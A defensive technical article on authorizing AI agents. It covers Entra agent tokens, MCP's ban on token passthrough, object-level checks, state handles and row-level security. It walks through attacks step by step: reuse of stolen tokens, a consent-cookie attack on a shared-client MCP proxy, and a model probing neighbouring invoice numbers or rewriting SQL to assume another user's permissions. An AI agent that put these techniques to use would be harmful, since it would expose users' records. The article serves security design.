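`oid` identifies the user's account, `idtyp` gives the account type, and Microsoft's `scp` claim lists the delegated scopes. `appid` identifies the client. Newer Microsoft tokens use `azp` instead, but Graph still accepts the older format. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas found the same arrangement in their test, with the user in `oid`, the agent identity in `appid` and the permission `Group.Read.All` in `scp`. When their agent obtained a token for itself, without a user, `oid` and `appid` both contained the agent's identifier, and the permission was in the `roles` claim.

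The on-behalf-of token identifies both Ana and the agent, as a delegation token under RFC 8693 would, but the agent is in the client claim instead of `act`. A service that looks only for `act` would miss the agent. Microsoft also defines its own claims, `xms_act_fct` and `xms_sub_fct`, which describe what kind of entity the actor and the subject are. Its .NET library has a function that returns the blueprint behind an agent's token, which a service could use to apply stricter rules to agents.

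The same page is inconsistent about who the actor is. In one place it describes the blueprint as the acting entity, but its advice on logs lists `azp` as the agent identity's identifier. The tokens Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded support the advice on logs, so an investigator at Ana's company could tell whether the invoice agent or the expenses agent had read a file.

### Who consents to the agent's access

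In the ordinary flow, the reporting service can't ask Ana to approve its access to Graph because she never interacts with the service directly. Its developers can solve this by listing the browser application as a known client of the service. Entra ID then shows Ana one approval screen that covers both the application's access to the service and the service's access to Graph.

Microsoft's instructions for agents conflict. In its guide to interactive agents, Microsoft describes a consent link that an agent can send its user, for example in a chat message. The link contains the agent identity as `client_id` and the setting `response_type=none`. The user logs in and approves the permissions, and Entra ID records this approval without issuing a token.

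Agent identities can't start interactive authorization, so users can't give them consent interactively. Microsoft added a notice of this restriction to its page on the on-behalf-of flow, according to Entra Diff, and anyone who tries gets the error `AADSTS82014`. A later edit, also on Entra Diff, clarifies that the restriction applies to child identities as well as blueprints, and Microsoft's version of the page for its cloud in China includes that wording. Developers should therefore treat the consent link as obsolete and have an administrator approve the permissions on the blueprint. Microsoft's planning guide still lists "User or admin consent" for agents that work with a logged-in user, but this single table entry seems to be left over from the earlier design.

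The children then inherit the blueprint's permissions. Microsoft requires the blueprint's developer to list the service, such as Graph, as one whose permissions the children can inherit, and an administrator to grant the permission itself. The grant applies to every present and future child in that organisation.

According to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, agents inherit either all of the delegated permissions that their blueprint has for a service or none. If an administrator approves `Files.Read.All` so that the invoice agent can read contracts, the expenses agent under the same blueprint gets it too. Entra ID also merges inherited scopes with those that the agent requests, so a request for one scope may return a token with several. Inherited permissions appear in an agent's tokens but not in the administrators' view of that agent.

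An administrator can avoid some of this by granting a permission directly to one agent identity. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas did this for a single user by calling Graph, and that step involved no approval screen. Their test user saw a consent prompt earlier, when the client application obtained Tc, but that prompt covered the application's access to the blueprint. Ana might likewise approve the accounts application's use of the company's agents without learning that one of them can read her files. As with the invoices, her employer may reasonably decide that for her.

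### Permissions that agents can't have

The intersection rule gives little protection when the user has very broad permissions. If the company's chief administrator asked an agent to tidy up some accounts, the administrator's permissions would allow almost anything, and only the agent's own permissions would limit what it could do.

Microsoft refuses agents some of the most powerful permissions, even if an administrator tries to grant them. The blocked permissions include `User.ReadWrite.All`, which gives control of all user accounts, and `Directory.AccessAsUser.All`, which would let an agent use the company directory with the logged-in user's access. Agents also can't hold certain administrative roles, such as Global Administrator. Microsoft's reason is that many of these powers are meant for human administrators who act with careful intent.

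Microsoft restricts agents less than its summary suggests. The summary says that agents can have only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but Microsoft's list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to agents, and Entra ID blocked only 97, about 9 per cent. The low percentage is not alarming in itself, because most permissions don't threaten a whole organisation. It is more worrying that Compass Security considered six of the allowed Graph permissions dangerous, and found that some allowed permissions had effects similar to blocked ones.

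The block also has little effect on access to ordinary private data. Agents can still get delegated permissions to read mail and files, because Microsoft regards those permissions as limited to what the user can access. Graph protects Ana's contracts by checking her access.

### What the flow can't do

An agent can't use this flow to exchange its own token for a user's. Microsoft states that on-behalf-of requests work only for user accounts. If the invoice agent runs at night under its own identity and needs to read a contract as Ana, it has no token from her to put in `assertion`. It has to use application permissions or wait until she logs in.

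For agents that do both kinds of work, Microsoft recommends implementing both flows and choosing the token according to the operation. The host's code should choose based on whether a user is present. It must not fall back on the agent's own token when Graph denies a request made with Ana's token.

Microsoft also lets a company give an agent its own user account, for instance so that it can have a mailbox. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas found that tokens for these accounts also have `user` in `idtyp`, so that value doesn't prove that a person made the request. The `oid` claim identifies the agent's account. Microsoft's library has a separate function for detecting these accounts.

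The flow also can't specify the task. Answering Ana's question requires one contract, but the host's token requests, like those in RFC 8693, don't name a record. The new token lets the agent read any of her 1,200 files until it expires, almost 55 minutes later in Microsoft's sample response for the ordinary flow.

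## Why does the Model Context Protocol forbid token passthrough?

So far, the agent's host has called the invoice service directly. If the company uses MCP, an MCP server sits between them. The server offers tools such as `get_invoice` to any application with an MCP client, and it calls the invoice service to do the work. The invoice service is then the upstream API, although some MCP pages call it "downstream".

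The MCP server therefore has two roles in OAuth. It acts as a resource server for the MCP client in the agent's host. When it calls the invoice service, it acts as a client and must present its own token.

The quickest way to get that second token is to copy the first one from the incoming request into the outgoing request. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it. Bluchet (2026), in *Authenticating an MCP Server to an External API*, describes doing this in his garage software, whose MCP server had to look up car parts in a separate application. It worked, and the parts application could identify the user making the request.

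### How the rules developed

The first release of MCP, in November 2024, did not forbid token passthrough. It left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update to OAuth 2.0. It let an MCP server act as its own authorization server. If a tool needed the user's account at another company, the server sent the user there to log in, kept the token it received, and issued a different token to the MCP client. But the revision did not require a server to check that a token had been issued for it, and did not forbid the server from forwarding a client's token to another service.

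Both rules date from the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol. According to its changelog, that revision classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the server they want a token for. A new security practices page that came with the revision banned passthrough. The November 2025 revision kept the ban and added a way for servers to request more scopes when a tool needs them.

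The current revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, leaves the ban on token passthrough unchanged. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now compare the authorization server's identifier, when its response includes one, with the identifier they recorded at the start of the login. They also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. The revision removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls uses a handle passed as an ordinary tool argument. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the MCP project, describes the aim as making the trust between hosts, servers and authorization servers more explicit and verifiable.

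No newer revision seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) counted five stages in the protocol's history at that point, which matches the five versions here.

### What the current rules require

Suppose the MCP server in front of the invoice service has the identifier `invoice-mcp`, a short name for its full address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Ana's first question about an invoice leads to these steps:

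1. The MCP client calls the server without a token. The server refuses with HTTP status 401 and points to a metadata document, which names the authorization server to use.
2. The client opens the authorization server's login page in Ana's browser. The request includes `resource=invoice-mcp`.
3. Ana logs in and approves. The client receives a code and trades it for a token, sending `resource=invoice-mcp` again.
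4. The client sends the token in a header with the tool call, and repeats it with every later request.
5. The MCP server validates the token, including its audience, before it runs the tool.

The `resource` parameter comes from RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*. It protects Ana if her agent also connects to a malicious server, such as one that offers weather forecasts. Without the parameter, the token the client sends to the weather server might also work at `invoice-mcp`, and whoever runs the weather server could use it there. The parameter lets the authorization server issue a token whose only audience is the weather server.

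Clients must send the `resource` parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. Such a server may ignore the parameter and issue a token with no useful audience, so the protection depends on the MCP server checking the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the MCP server to reject any token that doesn't name it in the audience claim, unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient.

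The rules for handling tokens are short:

- The client must not send the MCP server any token except those from that server's authorization server.
- The MCP server must accept only tokens that are valid for its own resources, and must not "accept or transit any other tokens".
- If the MCP server calls an upstream API with an access token, this must be a separate token from the upstream API's authorization server. The MCP server must not pass on the token it received from its client.

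The specification doesn't define how the MCP server should get the separate token. peteski22 (2025) objected in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 version banned passthrough without providing a standard way to authenticate to upstream APIs, so that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The current text adds only that the server "may" act as an OAuth client to the upstream API.

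The objection is fair, but a single mandatory method would be hard to specify because upstream APIs belong to many organisations with different authorization servers. If one authorization server issues tokens for both services, the MCP server can use token exchange. If the upstream API belongs to an outside company, the MCP server can send the user to that company to log in. The MCP server can also authenticate as itself with client credentials, which has very different consequences for Ana's invoices.

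### A forwarded token and an exchanged one

Ana's company has one authorization server for everything. Forwarding and exchange then differ in these messages:

| Message | With forwarding | With token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MCP client to MCP server | `get_invoice(number=212)` with Ana's token | the same |
| MCP server to authorization server | none | Ana's token, and a request for the audience `invoice-service` |
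| Authorization server to MCP server | none | a new token with Ana as subject, `invoice-service` as audience and `invoice-mcp` as actor |
| MCP server to invoice service | request for invoice 212 with Ana's original token | request for invoice 212 with the new token |

When an MCP server forwards a token, both the server and the service it calls have to accept that token. The invoice service should reject a token whose audience is `invoice-mcp`, and the MCP server should reject one whose audience is `invoice-service`. Forwarding a token with a single audience works only when one of the two skips the audience check. In Bluchet's case, the token's audience was the MCP address of his garage application, so the parts application was accepting a token issued for a different service.

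With token exchange, each service receives a token meant for it. The authorization server can also refuse the exchange, for instance if the company hasn't allowed `invoice-mcp` to reach the payment service.

Ana is the subject in both columns, so an invoice service that looks up her permissions will return invoice 212 and refuse invoice 7311 whether the MCP server forwarded her token or exchanged it. Passthrough doesn't give her the broad access of a service account, so the ban must have other reasons.

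### Do the reasons for the ban hold up?

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several, and they are not equally strong.

#### Reuse of stolen tokens

Suppose Ana's token for the canteen's ordering application leaks. A thief sends it to the MCP server, which forwards it unchecked to the invoice service. If the invoice service relies on the MCP server to have validated the token, the thief can read Ana's 400 invoices. If either service checked the token's audience, the thief could use it only in the ordering application. This is a strong reason to forbid passthrough, although it supports the audience check more directly.

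The guide also warns about an attacker who takes over one service and uses the tokens found there at others. If the company forwards tokens, an attacker who controls the MCP server can use every arriving token directly at the invoice service and any other service that accepts it. If the company exchanges tokens instead, the attacker can still exchange arriving tokens using the MCP server's credentials, but can reach only the services that the authorization server permits for `invoice-mcp`. An administrator can also stop further exchanges by disabling that one client.

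#### Bypassing the MCP server's controls

The MCP server might limit each agent to 50 invoices an hour. If the client's token also works at the invoice service, the client can call that service directly and avoid the limit. With token exchange, the client never holds a token that the invoice service accepts.

This matters only if the MCP server has controls to bypass. According to the guide, a server that only relays requests may need controls later, and separate tokens make them easier to add. This reason concerns maintenance more than security, but it is sensible because changing the tokens later means reconfiguring every deployment.

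#### Misleading logs

When the MCP server forwards Ana's token, the invoice service's log shows Ana and perhaps the agent that obtained the token, but not the MCP server that sent the request. An exchanged token can name the MCP server as well. The MCP server may also be unable to log which client is calling, because a token issued for another service can be a string that the server can't interpret.

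The argument supports exchanging tokens rather than forwarding them, but not every method that MCP allows. If the MCP server replaces the forwarded token with one from the client credentials grant, the invoice service logs every request as coming from the MCP server, and Ana no longer appears in the log.

#### A confused upstream API

According to the guide, forwarding a token can create a confused deputy because the upstream API may treat the token as if it came from the MCP server, or assume that another service has validated it. Forwarding alone doesn't meet Siu and colleagues' condition, because the request carries Ana's rights and not the server's. The condition is met if the invoice service gives extra trust to anything that arrives from the MCP server, for example by returning any invoice to a caller on the server's network address. The main fault is then that extra trust, and an exchanged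 token sent from the same address would get the same treatment.

Most of these arguments are reasons to check a token's audience, which OAuth's profile for signed access tokens already requires. The ban adds a restriction only when a token passes that check at both services.

### Tokens with two audiences

The audience claim, `aud`, can hold a list. If Ana's token had `["invoice-mcp", "invoice-service"]` in `aud`, the MCP server could forward the token to the invoice service, and it would pass the audience check at both.

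An MCP server for Nextcloud, a suite for file storage and collaboration, works this way by default. Its developers explain the choice in a design record, Nextcloud MCP Server's *ADR-005* (2025). Their server had been accepting tokens issued for itself and sending them straight on to Nextcloud. They classed this as a critical vulnerability and replaced it with two modes:

- In the default mode, the token should have both the MCP server and Nextcloud in its audience. The MCP server checks for its own name and sends the same token to Nextcloud, which is responsible for checking for its own.
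- In the optional mode, the MCP server exchanges the token under RFC 8693 for one whose audience is Nextcloud.

The record claims that both modes fully comply with MCP's security practices. For the default mode, this depends on which MCP text applies. The security guide defines passthrough as accepting tokens without validating that they were issued to the MCP server and then passing them on. The Nextcloud server validates them, so it doesn't meet that definition. But the authorization rules require a separate token for the upstream API and forbid passing on the client's token, with no exception for tokens that have a second audience. By the plain wording of those rules, the default mode is still passthrough.

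The code changed less than described in the record. Like the old version, the new default mode accepts a token that has the MCP server in its audience and forwards it. In the record's sample tests, the server must reject a token that lacks Nextcloud's audience, but the developers dropped that check from the final version because each recipient of this type of OAuth token is responsible only for checking that the audience includes itself. The improvement therefore depends on the authorization server adding Nextcloud to the audience and on Nextcloud rejecting tokens without it.

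The record's threat model has a similar weakness. It covers a thief who steals a token from the MCP side and uses it directly against Nextcloud, and it lists the requirement for both audiences as a protection because such a token is harder to obtain. But in the default mode, every working token has both audiences, so the thief can use any working token they steal. The record is correct that in the exchange mode, the stolen token is useless at Nextcloud.

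Giving a token two audiences also makes its scopes less precise, because each scope applies at every service that recognises it. Using two audiences goes against the IETF's advice to limit each token to one resource server where feasible.

The argument for the default mode is that it's simple, needs no extra network call and works with authorization servers that don't support token exchange. The developers estimate that a new exchange takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, while the language model takes 2 to 10 seconds to produce its output. They estimate that the exchange takes up 1 to 2 per cent of the total time, although their figures allow for about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The server can also keep an exchanged token for up to five minutes, which cuts the delay to about a millisecond. It stores each one under a hash of the user's incoming token, so one user's request can't retrieve another user's token.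 However, a revoked permission may keep working for those few minutes if Nextcloud relies on the token alone.

If a company's authorization server supports token exchange, saving a tenth of a second is a poor reason to issue a token with two audiences instead. If the server doesn't support exchange, a two-audience token still identifies the user to the upstream API, which a shared service account doesn't. A company that uses a two-audience token should know that it is departing from MCP's rules, and should confirm that both services check the audience.

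Some products openly forward tokens. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* states that the company's server passes its clients' OAuth tokens directly to upstream APIs. By default, the server accepts only tokens whose audience is on a configured list. The sample list contains one address for the API and one for the MCP server, so a server configured this way would accept a token issued only for the API. The `allow_any_audience` setting turns off the audience check.

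### The attack on proxies that share one client identifier

MCP's documentation uses the term "confused deputy" mainly for a different attack, which affects MCP proxy servers. These servers connect many MCP clients to an outside company's API. Each proxy has one fixed OAuth client ID with that company's authorization server, no matter which application is using the proxy.

Suppose Ana keeps her calendar with an outside provider, and a proxy with the identifier `calendar-proxy` connects MCP clients to it. The proxy lets new clients register automatically. The attack then runs as follows:

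1. Ana connects an ordinary application through the proxy. The provider shows her an approval screen for `calendar-proxy`, she approves, and the provider sets a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the address for returning authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for the new client.
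4. Ana clicks it. Her browser goes to the provider with the identifier `calendar-proxy` and the cookie, so the provider skips the approval screen.
5. The provider sends a code to the proxy, which trades it for a token for Ana's calendar.
6. The proxy creates a code of its own for the new client and sends Ana's browser to the attacker's website with it.
7. The attacker trades this code for a token for the proxy, and reads Ana's calendar through it.

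Ana approved `calendar-proxy` once, for an application she knew. The provider can't tell that a different application is now using the same identifier. The proxy is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its access to Ana's calendar for someone who has no right to it. But no language model is involved, and no one asks for the wrong record.

The other safeguards don't stop this attack. The return address matches the one on file because the attacker registered it. PKCE protects an authorization code from anyone except the party that started the login, and here the attacker started it. The final token correctly names the proxy as its audience, and the proxy doesn't forward the provider's token, so it has obeyed the ban on passthrough.

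The proxy can prevent this by asking Ana about each client separately before it sends her to the provider. It must keep a list of the clients she has approved and show a consent page for any client that isn't on it. The page must give the client's name, the permissions it would get at the provider, and the address to which the proxy will return the code. If the proxy remembers her approval in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to that client, because a cookie recording only that Ana has consented would let the proxy skip the consent page for other clients, just as the provider skips its own.

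OAuth clients use a random value called `state` to match a login reply to the request that started it. The proxy must also wait until Ana approves the consent page before storing this value. If it stored the value earlier, an attacker could build a request that skipped the page, and the proxy would accept the reply.

This protection depends on Ana reading the page. A client chooses its own name when it registers automatically, so the attacker could call theirs "Calendar Assistant". The return address is harder to disguise, unless the application runs on Ana's own computer, where the address is `localhost`.

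The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic client registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, in which a client's identifier is the web address of a file describing it. An attacker then has to publish such a file or use someone else's. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision explains that an attacker can give the address of a legitimate client's file and receive the authorization code on a `localhost` port, while the user sees the legitimate client's name. Unknown clients can still connect without prior arrangement, so a proxy needs the separate consent page under the new method too, although the rule mentions only dynamically registered clients.

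### What a compliant server may still do

MCP makes authorization optional, so a server without a login can still be an MCP server. Servers that use HTTP "should" follow the authorization rules, and the base specification allows clients and servers to negotiate their own methods.

Local servers are exempt. They run on the user's own machine and usually exchange messages with the host through STDIO, the standard input and output that an operating system gives every program. They should not follow MCP's OAuth rules, and should take their credentials from the environment, such as a variable that someone set when installing the server. The invoice service can check Ana's permissions if that variable holds her own credential, but not if it holds a key that the whole accounts department shares. STDIO is also the default for Apollo's server, whose authentication code doesn't run in that mode.

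An optional MCP extension lets companies manage access to MCP servers centrally, so employees get the connected servers when they first log in instead of logging in to each one separately. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The extension controls who can use an MCP server but doesn't determine whose rights the server uses upstream.

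The largest gap is in that upstream request. MCP requires a separate token but doesn't require it to represent the user. A server can validate Ana's token perfectly, set it aside, and call the invoice service with a token from the client credentials grant. If the invoice service checks the token's subject against each record, the outcomes are:

| Token sent to the invoice service | Allowed by MCP's rules | Subject | Result when Ana's agent asks for invoice 7311 |
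|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's token, forwarded | no | Ana | refused |
| Exchanged token | yes | Ana | refused |
| The MCP server's own token | yes | the MCP server, which may read all 10,000 | returned |

A developer who removes passthrough in the easiest way can therefore give Ana broader access than she had before. The server then follows the specification but again has the confused deputy problem described for the service account.

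Bluchet avoided the worst of this when he replaced passthrough in his garage software. His server now authenticates to the parts application with its own client credentials and adds a header naming the owner as the user it is acting for. If the server's code fills in the header from the validated token, the model can't change it, and the parts application can look up that user's permissions.

The header is still weaker than an exchanged token. The parts application has to accept whatever name the server sends, so a bug or a break-in at the server could expose every user's data, including that of people who haven't logged in for months. With exchange, the server needs a valid token from a user before it can act with that user's rights. The header is reasonable between two small applications with the same owner, if the upstream API accepts it only from that server. For 10,000 invoices and a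 department of clerks, exchange is the better choice.

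## How does a resource server check the record the model chose?

The invoice service now has a token with Ana as its subject, which came from either the agent's host or an MCP server. It also has an invoice number that the model wrote. It must decide whether Ana may perform this operation on this particular invoice, which is the object-level check. That check is one of five conditions, and the service should allow the request only if all of them hold:

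```
allow =  the token is genuine and has not expired
     AND the token's audience includes this service
     AND the token's scope covers the operation
     AND (user, operation, record) ∈ R
     AND the company's policy for this agent permits the request
```

R is still the set of permissions, but each entry now includes the operation, because a clerk who may read an invoice can't necessarily approve it. The user is the token's subject. The agent is the party in the token's `act` claim or, if there is none, the client in `client_id`.

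Suppose the company lets Ana approve invoice 212 herself but doesn't accept approvals through an agent. Her agent sends three requests with the exchanged token, whose only scope is `invoices.read`:

| Condition | Read 212 | Read 7311 | Approve 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token is genuine and current | yes | yes | yes |
| Audience includes the invoice service | yes | yes | yes |
| Scope covers the operation | yes | yes | no |
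| Ana may do this to this invoice | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for the agent permits it | yes | yes | no |
| Result | returned | refused | refused |

The wording of a refusal matters because the model will usually read it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. Retrying is useful after a badly formatted date, but after a refusal for invoice 7311 the model might try 7312. The service can keep the model from learning which numbers are in use by giving the same answer, such as "no invoice with this number is available to you", whether the invoice doesn't exist or Ana may not see it. MCP also requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, which slows down guessing.

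### Why a scope can't replace the check

The scope can't distinguish a request for invoice 212 from one for invoice 7311, because both carry the same token. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about OAuth scopes in general, noting that `files.read` doesn't specify which documents a task needs and `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient.

Programmers were leaving out the object-level check long before agents existed. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, which summarizes an entry in a well-known list of API security risks, describes attackers who replace the ID of their own record with someone else's, and an API that returns the record without checking permissions. The attack is easier when the IDs are consecutive numbers, as invoice numbers often are.

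A company could try to make each user's token list the records that the user may access. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel management system in which many hotels share database tables and each user's token lists the hotels that the user may access. The encoded list took 693 bytes for 200 hotels and 3.9 kB for 1,000, below the system's working limit of 7 kB.

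At that rate, Ana's 400 invoice numbers would fit, but the 10,000 that a finance director can see would take about 39 kB. The list would also be out of date as soon as Ana gained or lost access to an invoice. This method suits hotels better because a user has few of them and the list probably changes less often. The service still needs an object-level check to compare each requested record with the list.

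### Should the agent's own permissions count too?

Without the fifth condition, the agent can do anything that Ana can do within the token's scope. This is the simplest arrangement to maintain because administrators manage only people's permissions. Ana also sees the same invoices through the agent as in her browser. But the company can't be more cautious about an agent than about a person.

A company that wants a separate limit on the agent can set it record by record, as in `(agent, target) ∈ R`. The agent then needs its own permission for every invoice that any user might ask about. If the whole accounts department uses the agent, it probably needs permission for all 10,000 invoices, so the limit blocks almost nothing. These broad permissions also become dangerous if the host ever sends the agent's token instead of Ana's.

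It seems better to limit the agent by type of operation or data. For example, besides refusing approvals, the company could deny the invoice agent access to invoices in a legal dispute. Such rules block real requests without giving the agent a standing right to all the records.

This can confuse users. Ana might open a disputed invoice in her browser and then find that the agent can't read it. Because she already knows the invoice exists, the service can safely explain that the restriction applies to the agent. Without that explanation, she may report a fault or paste the invoice into the chat herself.

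Surapani and colleagues treat the user's rights and the policy of the organisation running the agent as separate limits. Both are needed because the organisation may prohibit something the user asks for, and it may also offer a tool that some users have no right to use.

### Taking the user's identity from the token

To check the fourth condition, the service must know who the user is. It should read the user's identity from the token after verifying the signature, and ignore any identity given elsewhere in the request. In the hotel system, a proxy in front of the server removes all identity headers that clients send, so a false header can't reach the application code.

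Baig and colleagues tested this boundary with seven kinds of bad request, including one that gave the user's identity only in a header, one with a token whose list of hotels they had extended without re-signing it, and one with an unsigned token. The server returned HTTP status 401 for every request. They didn't create a valid token for the experiment, so they didn't test whether the server accepts one.

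A service can also misread a genuine token. While building the system, the team found that the system's Python code accepted digits from any script, such as Arabic-Indic digits, and converted them to ordinary numbers. So an administrator could create two groups that had different-looking names but gave access to the same hotel. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, with no leading zeros.

Tools can still have arguments that name people. If Ana asks which invoices her colleague Ben entered, the model can call `list_invoices(entered_by="ben")`. The argument "ben" is a search condition, and the service should apply it only to the 400 invoices that Ana may read. Baig and colleagues describe such an argument as a choice "within the entitlement and never a widening of it".

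### State handles in MCP

In MCP, handles have replaced the session IDs under which servers previously stored data between calls. A server returns a handle from one tool, and the model passes it back in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Suppose Ana asks her agent to put several invoices into a batch for payment:

1. The model calls `create_batch()`. The MCP server validates Ana's token, creates the batch and returns the handle `batch_q7f2`.
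2. The server stores the batch under the key `ana:batch_q7f2`. It takes "ana" from the token.
3. The model calls `add_invoice(batch="batch_q7f2", number=212)`. The server again takes "ana" from the token, combines it with the handle and finds the batch.
4. Ben sees the handle in a chat log that Ana shared, and his agent calls `view_batch(batch="batch_q7f2")`. The server looks for `ben:batch_q7f2`, finds nothing and refuses.

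The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools calls the handle "a name, not a capability". MCP's security guide forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends the combined key from step 2 and random handles that are hard to guess.

The invoice number in step 3 needs its own check. The model might try to add invoice 7311, which Ana doesn't have access to, to a batch she owns. The MCP server should send the request to the invoice service with Ana's rights and let that service refuse it.

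In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of other agents. He compares them with the IDs of Google documents, which appear in web addresses and browser histories. Google controls access through the document's access list, so the ID doesn't have to be secret.

Session IDs were less visible but had the same weakness. Alexander reports that MCP's Python library looked up a session by its ID without checking that the caller was the user who had started it. Anyone else with a valid login who learned a session's ID could take over that session. MCP's earlier guidance advised servers to combine the session ID with the user's ID, and Descope, which sells login software, notes that the rule for handles is almost the same.

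The combined key prevents a user from sharing work with a colleague. Alexander wanted handles partly to allow such sharing, which the old sessions didn't support. If the server stores a batch under `ana:batch_q7f2`, Ben can't open it even when Ana wants him to. A server that supports sharing should instead keep a list of permitted users for each batch and check the token's subject against it.

Servers without a login can't check who is calling, so anyone with the handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Relying on the handle alone is acceptable for a shopping basket on a public website, but it is a poor way to protect a company's invoices.

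MCP's rules are less specific for ordinary records. Servers must "implement proper access controls", but the page on tools doesn't define "proper", and it recommends but doesn't require checking the caller against each handle. A record number needs the same check because it can be used like a handle. For example, GitHub's MCP server returns a pull request's number when it creates one and accepts that number in later calls.

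### Where the check can run

A gateway is a program that inspects requests on their way to the MCP servers. Since July 2026, every MCP request over HTTP has carried the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can read them without opening the message. It could use these headers to block all canteen staff from calling `get_invoice`, but not to tell a request for invoice 212 from one for invoice 7311, because the headers are identical for both.

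A server can use the `x-mcp-header` setting to have clients copy a chosen argument into a header as well. The gateway could then read the invoice number, but it would need an up-to-date copy of the invoice permissions to check whether the user may access that invoice. It makes more sense to run this object-level check closer to the data.

#### In the API's own code

Programmers can add the check to each function that returns an invoice. This is easy to understand, and the code already has all the invoice's details, but the check is easy to forget. Baig and colleagues point out that if every tool has to add its own filter, the number of places where one can be left out grows with the number of tools multiplied by the number of tables. With 12 tools and 5 tables, there could be 60 such places. A missing filter causes no error, because the tool still runs and returns more than it should.

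#### In a policy service

The API can check whether Ana may read invoice 7311 by querying a separate service that holds the company's access rules. The service returns "no", so the API refuses the request. Security engineers call the service the decision point and the API the enforcement point.

Checking permissions through a policy service lets several applications use one set of rules, so the invoice and contract services can't apply different rules about what a clerk may see. It adds a network call to each request, and the API must refuse requests while the policy service is unavailable. A programmer can still forget to call the service.

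Lists are harder to check than single records. If Ana asks for all her overdue invoices, the API can't practically check 10,000 invoices with the policy service one at a time. The policy service needs to return a condition that the API can add to the database query.

#### In the database

With row-level security, the database applies the condition itself. In PostgreSQL, a rule for Ana's company could look like this:

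```
CREATE POLICY readable_invoices ON invoices
FOR SELECT USING (
  EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM invoice_access a
    WHERE a.invoice_number = invoices.number
      AND a.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')
  )
);
```

The table `invoice_access` lists which user may read which invoice. Before each query, the invoice service sets `app.user_id` to the subject of the verified token. Once an administrator turns on row-level security for the table, a query for invoice 7311 returns no rows for Ana, even if the programmer forgot to add a filter. A query for overdue invoices searches only the 400 invoices she may read.

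PostgreSQL doesn't normally apply these rules to the account that owns the table, so the service should connect with a different account. That other account can still change `app.user_id`, so if a tool runs SQL that the model writes, that SQL could change whose permissions apply. Some databases can lock the user's identity for as long as the connection lasts, and Baig and colleagues used SQL Server for this in one part of their design.

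A filter can also make an answer misleading. If Ana asks for the company's total unpaid invoices, the agent will add up the ones she may read and could present the sum as the company's total. In one busy table of the hotel system, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from every user. These omissions disclose nothing, but the tool should return a note to the model that its results cover only the records the user may read.

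### The two enforcement points in the hotel system

Baig and colleagues compare a filter in the database with a mandatory query path in the application. Their system runs on MySQL, which has no built-in row-level security, so they build the database filter from views, which are stored queries that programs can use like tables.

In the database version, the application's account has access to the views but not to the tables underneath. Each view returns only rows for the hotels on the current user's list. If a programmer writes a query directly against a table, MySQL rejects it with error 1142.

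In the application version, the database stays as it is, and one module builds every query. The module requires the user's list of hotels to create a query, and it always adds the filter. The function that runs queries accepts only objects from this module. If a tool passes it ordinary SQL text, the program stops with a `TypeError`.

The two versions differ most when some code bypasses the filter, for instance by opening its own database connection:

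| | Views in the database | Mandatory query path |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | a view for each table, helper functions and restricted accounts | none |
| A programmer forgets the filter | the view applies it anyway | the module applies it, or the program stops |
| Code bypasses the filter | error 1142 and no data | data from every hotel |

The views are safer, but on MySQL they are less safe than the table suggests, because the list of hotels is in a variable that the application's account can change. An attacker who can run any SQL through that account could set the variable to another hotel and then query the view.

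Both versions must also filter every table that a query combines. A query might start with one hotel's reservations and add each guest's details from a second table. In the worst-affected relationship, 15.72 per cent of rows linked one hotel's record to another hotel's, and the linked records that the team inspected contained names and telephone numbers. Filtering only the reservations would have exposed them. The invoice service would have the same problem if it filtered invoices but not the payment notes it added to them.

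The production system uses the mandatory query path because changing the main database needs formal approval. The team tested the views on a local copy of the database structure and observed error 1142. They also analysed the production server's source code and found that every tool with database access went through the module.

### Why one version of the filter was 57 times slower

A database uses an index, a sorted structure like the index of a book, to find rows quickly. With an index on the hotel number, MySQL can go directly to one hotel's rows. Baig and colleagues found that this advantage can disappear when a user has several hotels and the filter has to read the list of hotels from a variable.

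Such a filter can turn the list of hotels into a small temporary table with `JSON_TABLE` and join it to the main table, so that MySQL can look up each hotel's rows in the index. The more obvious approach is to pass each row's hotel number to a function such as `JSON_CONTAINS`, which tests whether the number is on the list, but MySQL then has to read the entire index because it can't look up the function's result there.

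For a list of three hotels, the median times were:

| How the query tests the hotel number | How MySQL uses the index | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| `JSON_CONTAINS` | reads all of it | 5,781 ms |
| `FIND_IN_SET` | reads all of it | 1,330 ms |
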